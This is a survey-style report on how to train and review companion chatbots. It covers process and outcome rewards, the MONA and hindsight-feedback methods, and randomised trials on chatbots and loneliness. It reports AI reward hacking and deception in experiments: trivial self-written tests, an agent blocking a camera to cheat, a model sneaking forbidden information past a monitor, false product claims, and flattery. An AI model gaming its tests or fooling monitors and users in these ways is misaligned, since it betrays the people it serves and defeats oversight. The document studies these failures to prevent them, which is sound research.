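Step-level rewards became less popular in 2025, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The best-known example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded a preliminary version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers, which a program checked against an answer key or by running the model's code on test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among people who work on AI.

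DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects develop, records the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A solver trained against a learned grader ends up exploiting the grader's mistakes, and developers then have to retrain the grader, which takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

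Learned graders have the same problem when they score outcomes. DeepSeek therefore avoided outcome reward models on reasoning tasks, preferring to check answers with a program rather than estimate their quality with a neural network. In mathematics, such programs can check answers much more easily than steps.

Other teams also had trouble rewarding individual steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a solver that learned to write its whole solution as one step because the scoring rule happened to penalise solutions with more steps. Solvers also earned high scores for steps with no content, and in one run rewards and accuracy both fell sharply at training step 365. The remedy was to add rewards for checkable answers. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports attempts to divide reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and to score the pieces with a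 language model, fixed rules or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these process rewards helped at any of the three model sizes. Any plausible signal differed too much between linear algebra and logic to be useful as a general method.

Reasoning models also made a popular shortcut for labelling steps less useful. Instead of paying people to label a step, researchers can have a model continue from it many times and label it correct if the model usually reaches the right answer. *Athena* (2025) tried this with a reasoning model and labelled more than 98% of steps correct, because the model usually corrected earlier mistakes. Similarly, if a chatbot urges a user to stay in the conversation and the user rings a friend anyway, labelling replies by their results would miss the problem with the chatbot's reply.

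Automatic checkers can misjudge answers even in mathematics. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several and found that they rejected some right answers and accepted some wrong ones. One could lose the exponent when it read a². Such programs cost little to run, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that developers have to rewrite the rules for every new setting and that a badly written rule is easy to exploit.

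Training on answers alone also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and sometimes a mix of English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a crude process reward, based on the share of words in the right language, and kept it although it slightly lowered performance.

The part of the R1 work that probably matters most for chatbots is the training on ordinary conversation. DeepSeek had no answer key for this, so it used learned graders to judge the replies. One learned from 66,000 pairs of replies that another DeepSeek model had ranked for helpfulness. The other learned from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, which makes it an automated form of conduct review. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

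### Grading proofs

By November 2025, DeepSeek had returned to grading reasoning, at least for proofs. A proof has no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a right answer through bad logic or lucky errors. They had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict the grades.

The verifier could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invented the faults it described. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a meta-verifier to do the same. With this check added to the verifier's training, the average quality of its criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its grades stayed as accurate as before, so a developer who looked only at the grades would have missed the improvement. The resulting system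 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate math competition in which the best human score was 90.

Learned graders of reasoning can therefore work well with enough care. A company that uses an AI to review chatbot transcripts could copy the meta-verifier by asking people to check the reviewer's stated reasons as well as its scores. But checking every message in six months of conversation can't establish that the conversations were good for someone, the way checking every step of a proof establishes that the proof is valid.

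### Tool use and missing steps

Tool use is a little closer to what a chatbot does with people. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks in which a model has to combine tools such as web search, weather records and a calculator. Annotators marked each step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer and rewrote it if it wasn't, which gave 1,731 step labels. The researchers trained reward models on separate data labelled by an AI. The process reward model's top choice was right more often than the outcome reward model's, by 19% when they ranked a base model's attempts and by 11% when they ranked a fine-tuned model's.

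Process supervision still did better when annotators judged whether each step was "reasonable", which is a looser standard than "correct". This is mildly encouraging for conduct review, which depends on similar judgments. However, Nath and colleagues chose tasks whose final answers a program could verify, so annotators always knew what a reasonable step should lead to.

Step checking can also emerge from training only on outcomes, as it did in DeepMind's outcome reward model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, tries to produce it deliberately with a method called TIPS. After writing out its thoughts, the model labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is right, but it is rewarded only for the prediction.

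On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A reward model trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5. The gain depended on the model writing out its reasoning. In a related model, training added 13.9 points with written reasoning and 0.7 without it.

The large improvement in step checking made less difference to the choice of answers. The same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% before training to 73.3% afterwards.

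An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its step checking, as measured by ProcessBench, peaked early and then got worse. The researchers think it found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the error. A version of the model that had first learned from R1's reasoning didn't have this problem. The researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses get shorter, but they could see the decline only because ProcessBench has step labels, since outcome scores alone would have shown steady progress.

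Gains were smaller on tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses tools. Across three models, accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, but one model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one set of questions. According to the paper, this is because agents often fail by leaving something out, such as a search they never ran, so no single step is wrong. A companion chatbot could fail a user in the same way by never asking about a friend who has stopped calling.

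### From solutions to conversations

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, a company should judge a companion chatbot by its conduct, since loneliness scores arrive late, are noisy and capture only part of what matters. But the evidence that process feedback works comes almost entirely from tasks with reliable measures of success. In most of these experiments, researchers judged process feedback by how many right answers it led to, which they could check immediately and with little effort. None of the experiments involved delayed outcomes or people whom the model's output might change.

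Conversations also lack an agreed list of correct steps. DeepMind discarded about 20% of its step labels even for grade-school arithmetic with a reference solution, because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Whether a chatbot should tell a user it is always there to talk depends on whether the user was bereaved last week or has been avoiding friends for a year. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) regard it as an open question whether process supervision learned in mathematics carries over even to medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut.

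In arithmetic, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also improves the steps. The same may not be true when the result is an effect on people, because bad conduct can improve the measured result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of manipulation that raises reported satisfaction. They argue for rewarding each action on its own merits, so that the model isn't rewarded for changing what users will later want. DeepMind researchers later developed this idea into a training method called MONA.

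The findings about failure probably transfer better than the findings about accuracy. Solvers exploited learned graders even in mathematics, where exploits are comparatively easy to spot. This supports Byrnes's warning about systems that learn to game their auditors, so a company should keep some of its reviewers out of training and use them only to check the finished model. Models also reached right answers through bad steps when training rewarded only the answers, so reviewers should read transcripts even when loneliness scores look good.

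TIPS is unlikely to offer a way around the missing list of correct steps, because a model trained to predict which users become lonelier may not learn to spot harmful replies. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the users have an ordinary chatbot and half have a clingy one, and that 30% of the first group and 33% of the second become lonelier. A model that always predicts "not lonelier" is right 68.5% of the time. A model that recognises every clingy conversation should still predict "not lonelier" for everyone, because most users of the clingy chatbot don't become lonelier either. Both models earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one that recognises clinginess.

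Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions would help in principle. The model could then answer 30% for one chatbot and 33% for the other, but this would reduce its average squared error by only about 0.1%. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for such noise if there are enough data, and a company with millions of users might have enough. The company would still have to assign the two chatbots at random and wait six months for the first label.

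## Training experiments with predicted and simulated consequences

A company that can't wait six months for its first label could train its chatbot on forecasts of what will happen to users. Two papers give opposite advice on how to do this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend that an overseer reward each action for its likely consequences, and that training never use the consequences that follow. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend in *RLHS* that evaluators give their ratings only after seeing consequences simulated by a language model.

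In foresight approval, an overseer rewards an action for its expected consequences, before seeing any. In hindsight feedback, an evaluator rates an interaction after learning its real or simulated consequences. Both methods can produce a training signal on the day of the conversation.

### Rewarding one action at a time

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does. In its ordinary form, it credits an action with every reward that follows. For an action a in situation s, it maximises:

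r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion and maximises:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve later outcomes. If a chatbot suggests that a lonely user call an old friend, the overseer might approve because the call would probably help. The approval does not depend on whether the user makes the call or returns in a better mood the next day.

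Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a series of actions, none of which would achieve it alone. For example, a chatbot might spend weeks making a user anxious to please it, and the user might then give cheerful answers to a loneliness questionnaire. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the early messages some of the credit for those answers, whereas MONA rewards each message only according to the overseer's judgment of it at the time.

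The main theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, all the later ones, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the overseer's opinion of it.

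A chatbot can still gain by convincing the overseer that a bad reply will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives from this training. A model might pursue a long plan for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it, or arrive at one by accident.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the DeepMind team trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on 649 short programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a piece of code. A second, fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The team ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each with the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether a good score for the code also reinforced how the model had written the tests.

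After about 500 training steps, the models under ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. MONA models scored lower on the tests they had written, but higher on tests the team had kept back. Both methods used step-level rewards, so those rewards alone had not prevented the cheating.

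The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often such cheating happens in practice. But a wellbeing chatbot would be in a similar position if it helped users set the goals that the company later used to score it.

The other experiment used a game in which an agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns a point for each box, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes in and earn two points. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data that DeepMind released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0%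 and 99.9%.

The overseer in this game was a program that had the value of every move under the intended strategy. When the researchers added noise to its estimates, agents had to plan further ahead to finish the task, and agents that planned too far ahead cheated. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning horizon at which agents got good results without cheating. This is encouraging for conduct review because human reviewers' forecasts will be noisy. But the researchers added only random noise, not a bias shared by all reviewers.

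### Letting outcomes back in

In the third environment, a model summarised applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to get forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not. The researchers then stopped using a language model's judgement of each summary as the approval. Instead, they had a frozen model make the decision from the summary and used the result. Training still optimised one step at a time, but the cheating returned, with the model learning to word its summaries so that the frozen model acted on the forbidden information.

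Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. They rank six ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Having the AI play out the rest of the task in a simulator comes fifth, just ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning. A model can't learn to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out, but they think using a simulator this way gives up most of the benefits of MONA.

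MONA can't stop a model from raising its score with a single action, which is an important limitation for chatbots. The researchers give the example of sycophancy within one reply. Each flattering reply from the withdrawn GPT-4o update could have won approval by itself.

The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems either. They think developers can still detect most reward hacking by monitoring, and MONA has the drawback that a model won't learn good strategies its overseer doesn't understand. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until the game was over. MONA would probably limit a companion chatbot less than a Go program, because helping a lonely person rarely requires a strategy that the overseer can't understand.

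Heath, an independent researcher, repackaged DeepMind's code for the camera game and reproduced its simpler version. The 91.5% and 0% figures come from DeepMind's own runs, so they are not an independent replication. Heath's new contribution was to replace the perfect overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a company would have. Two classifiers estimated the chances of intended behavior and of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval.

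In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's runs, and may not have learned enough to cheat or do the task, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Rating advice after seeing how it turns out

Liang's team at Princeton started from a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots that rewards the replies people rate highly. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess.

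Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. Both are averages of the utility that a user can expect after a conversation, but they use different beliefs about the world:

- **Foresight value** is the utility expected under the beliefs that the user holds after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is the utility expected under the beliefs of a world model, a language model that simulates what happens next and that developers can keep from seeing what the chatbot said.

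A chatbot's claim that a television has 8K resolution raises the foresight value even if the claim is false, while the hindsight value depends on the television's actual resolution.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. The chatbot can see these details, but the customer has to ask about them. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

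The utility score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying C therefore scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K.

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each task, it chose the better service in each of 11,000 pairs of conversations (10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation). In the immediate version it chose straight after the conversations, while in the hindsight version it was first shown whether the product the customer had chosen met the requirement.

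With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and utility at −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7B's own, less accurate simulations replaced those of the large simulator.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

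| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The rise in satisfaction under immediate feedback comes from the simulated customers. Real people gave the two chatbots almost the same first rating. A company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot with the much lower regret rate. However, the participants spent no money of their own, and the study took them about five minutes.

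Hindsight feedback also failed when a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The evaluator saw that the dishwasher met the requirement but didn't see the cheaper one, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for hiding it. Similarly, someone who has used a companion chatbot for six months may know that she is lonely, but she can't see how lonely she would have been without it.

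### Whether the two methods conflict

The experiments don't contradict each other, because each method blocks a different way for an AI to influence its own score.

| How a chatbot could raise its score | Under foresight approval | Under hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a single reply sound more helpful than it is | Works if the reply fools the overseer | Fails if the simulation reveals the bad result |
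| Use early replies to influence later events or ratings | Fails unless the overseer approves of the early replies | Works if the simulation responds to that influence |

Researchers disagree about which risk to accept. In discussing the Princeton method, Farquhar and colleagues cite their frozen-model experiment as an example of hindsight feedback failing. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to use foresight approval and find another remedy for sycophancy. The Princeton team argues that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, even inaccurate ones, because they don't depend on what it says.

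That argument is convincing for televisions, because nothing a chatbot says can change a screen's resolution. Liang and colleagues also treat preferences as fixed, so a customer who needed 8K before the conversation still needs it afterwards. But what a companion chatbot says can change the outcome, including what the user wants.

Suppose a chatbot gradually persuades a user that her friends aren't worth the effort. Six months later she might be content and rate the chatbot highly, so hindsight feedback would reward the replies that isolated her. A reviewer who read those replies could have rejected them on the first day. Counting how often she sees her friends would also help, because the count would show a drop even if she didn't mind seeing them less.

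On the other hand, a reviewer with no knowledge of outcomes may approve of replies that sound kind but do harm. A company could address both problems by showing reviewers how earlier users fared after different kinds of replies, then asking them to approve or reject the new model's replies without seeing what followed. The new model couldn't influence outcomes that had already been recorded, so most of the argument for MONA would still apply. Neither paper tested this combination.

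### Forecasting loneliness

A model can simulate the outcome of a shopping trip using only what the customer bought and whether it had the required feature. A simulator that forecast a user's loneliness six months ahead would need a lot of information about her life outside the chat, such as how she would otherwise spend her evenings and which friends still call her. It would also have to predict how a chatbot's reply tonight affects what she does tomorrow, how her friends respond when she cancels plans, and perhaps how the next version of the chatbot will talk to her.

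The forecasts would also have to be much more precise. In the shopping task, the two kinds of training produced utilities of −0.71 and 0.18, a gap so large that a rough simulator was good enough. An effect on loneliness might be only 0.05 standard deviations. If warm replies increased loneliness by that much and the simulator's estimate was 0.10 too low, it would forecast that they reduced loneliness, and training would make the chatbot even warmer.

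A simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each week counts 95% as much as the week before, a one-week simulation covers only 5% of the total weight, and a 26-week simulation covers about 74%. But the proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens, and forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look.

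The Princeton team checked its simulator against people. In ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 participants, the simulator preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are a good sign, but a simulator that disagreed with the majority in about a quarter of all scenarios could also produce that result. The check also compared choices made straight after a conversation, so it provides no evidence about forecasts over months.

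More recent simulators imitate users better, but they mostly predict immediate reactions. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a simulator learns from logs of real conversations to produce a user's private thoughts and a rating at every turn. When used to provide rewards, it matched separate AI judges and cut the computing needed for training by more than half. But a simulator that imitates users well will also reproduce their mistaken optimism about advice they haven't yet tried.

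*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts engagement, including the comments people write. Its predictions improved as the record of a person's past engagement grew from 10 entries to 150. A long record might also help forecast loneliness, but a company that rewarded its chatbot for predicted engagement would be training it to hold people's attention.

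Someone would also have to check the forecasts. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable and still omit what a simulator needs to reproduce that user's behavior. Its remedy is to simulate the user and have a judge compare the result with the real conversation. To check forecasts of loneliness, the company would have to compare them with how lonely real people were six months later, which would require the outcome study it had hoped to avoid.

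The study could still be worth doing, because a simulator that passed might be useful for several later models. But the study would need data from users the company had randomly assigned to different chatbots, because ordinary logs are confounded.

The company has the most data for checking forecasts against trial results, but it has an interest in favourable forecasts. Outside researchers or a regulator could withhold some trial results from the company, ask it to forecast them, and then publish its errors. They would have to repeat the check when a new model behaved in ways that earlier users had not encountered.

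### Asking users again two days later

Simulation is unnecessary when real consequences arrive quickly. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's reply, and to rate it again after a related email appears in their inbox (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). For example, someone who asked for travel advice might rate the advice again when a booking confirmation arrives.

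Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Judgements changed often:

| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Some participants had discovered mistakes. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed colleagues about it, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Others had compared the advice with other sources, including one who rated a reply as more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the subject.

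The evidence is weak, though. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and when five qualities are tested, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. The 71 pairs of ratings came from only eight people, and most of the recorded conversations were about homework.

The researchers can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the event that one should have known. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical, and one participant said the questions had made them warier of the chatbot's praise. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. A comparison group that rated replies twice without learning anything new in between would help separate these explanations.

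Still, the results fit the Princeton experiment, in which ratings of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome. Companies could collect second ratings for travel plans, recipes or code at little cost, and would probably learn something they can't learn from a thumbs-up.

A second rating after six months would be harder to interpret for companion chatbots. Some participants found their browsing history useful for reconstructing their reasoning after only two days, so after six months few people would remember which of several hundred conversations had mattered. A user who had become lonelier could only guess whether the chatbot had contributed, and might blame it or be grateful for its company.

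## Randomised trials with chatbot users

Researchers can estimate a chatbot's average effect on people by randomly assigning some to use it and others not to. A few trials instead give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves. These trials are especially useful for conduct review because they test whether people fare differently when a chatbot breaks a rule.

### Five levels of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks; 1,996 started and 1,820 reached the final session. Each person got one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own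 and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's replies towards a trait when added to its internal activations. They added the full vector for the friendliest version and half of it for a moderately friendly one, left ordinary Llama unchanged, and subtracted half or all of the vector for the two cold versions. Users can't easily change a trait produced this way by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted models that had been given only written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

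The researchers also randomly chose whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a second survey after a month with no further sessions.

The table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones over the four weeks. Positive numbers in the last two rows mean better health.

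| Outcome | Friendly minus cold | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | 7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | 0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | 5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

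After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. After the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because the friendly versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. A company that relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Friendly versions also improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but that benefit shrank too.

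Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a sign of attachment to the chatbot. Users of the friendly versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. But not every sign of attachment grew, as people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

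By the end of the study, 23% of participants had come to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependence. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the friendly version is also used for personal conversations. However, missing a chatbot at the end of a paid study is a mild form of dependence.

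The two health measures combine questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Friendliness had no detectable effect on either. Discussing personal matters rather than policy left people with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). This may be because talking about policy helped, not because talking about oneself hurt, since the personal group ended up about where people with a single session did. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials.

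OpenAI's rule against language that encourages emotional reliance rests on the assumptions that such language creates reliance and that reliance harms people's social lives. The trial supports the first assumption, since the friendly versions raised reliance by 2.7 points and made people sadder to stop using them. It provides no support for the second within four weeks.

The trial could also help reviewers decide how friendly a model should be allowed to be. People became most attached to the moderately friendly version, because the friendliest put some of them off. A rule that banned only gushing replies would therefore miss the moderately friendly version. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway in friendliness from ordinary Llama to that version.

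The steering vector changed several behaviors at once. Steered models also became more sycophantic, so nobody can tell from these results whether jokes, claims of emotion or flattery caused the attachment.

### Flattery, voices and memory

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery separately in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas.

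People who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for d is roughly 0.05 to 0.35. The agreeable-chatbot group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03, roughly −0.18 to 0.12). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family as a source of advice, a shift that appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

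Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the four main outcomes, including how well people felt understood by other humans, did not differ detectably between the agreeable and neutral groups. The researchers also chose dilemmas where agreement could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. Even so, this is probably the best evidence so far for a rule that reviewers can apply to a transcript. They can recognise automatic agreement on the day of a release, and a randomised trial has linked it to a slightly worse social life within three weeks. When 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one, so selecting a style by user preference would have favoured it.

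A trial by MIT and OpenAI had less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The March 2025 version reported that users of either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), no assigned condition had a significant effect, although the chatbots and their users had behaved differently across the groups.

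The association between heavier use and worse outcomes remained. In the March version, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Randomisation doesn't protect this comparison from confounding, because people chose how long to use the chatbot. Random assignment produced one difference in use. People given the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed used the chatbot for 4.4, but a gap of about two minutes is too small to test the effects of heavy use.

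Memory is another feature that a conduct standard might restrict. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user drawn from a survey, and a third's had no information about the user. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its usefulness changed over the five days, mostly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. But personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they took advice.

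The team designed the study to detect effects of d = 0.30, so it could easily have missed smaller ones, and five days is too short to learn much about friendships. But Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference to people's health or to the chatbot's appeal over four weeks. Reviewers currently have better evidence for restricting flattery than memory.

### Compared with what

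Trials have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots make people lonelier, and much of the conflict comes from what the comparison group was doing. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would otherwise have done, and that the choice of comparison can even reverse the result.

In De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a stranger online or on YouTube, or did nothing. No group spent the time with a friend. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and doing nothing didn't reduce it. A trial that compared the chatbot only with YouTube would therefore have found a benefit, while one that compared it only with the stranger would have found little difference.

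The same research varied the chatbot's manner. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a bot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one had a small effect, and one that was also friendly and empathetic had the largest. A conduct standard based on this result would require warmth, but the researchers measured loneliness right after a 15-minute conversation, which is also when Kirk and colleagues' friendly versions looked best.

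Researchers at the University of British Columbia ran a similar comparison for two weeks with 296 first-semester students. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), some students chatted every day with "Sam", a bot designed as an ideal supportive friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely on day 15, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing.

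Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a reviewer who scored the transcripts for empathy would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The students showed empathy in return more often to a person than to Sam. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it, and a standard that covers only the chatbot's replies wouldn't measure that. They also caution that Sam didn't make anyone lonelier, and that it might help people who have fewer chances to meet others than students do.

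In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and surveyed them on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

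Word games are a good comparison for judging what Replika adds to ten minutes on a phone, since both groups had a daily task. A waiting list controls for less. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish by giving about half of 486 American students access and telling the rest to wait six weeks. The app's chatbot recommends activities, many involving other people, such as complimenting someone.

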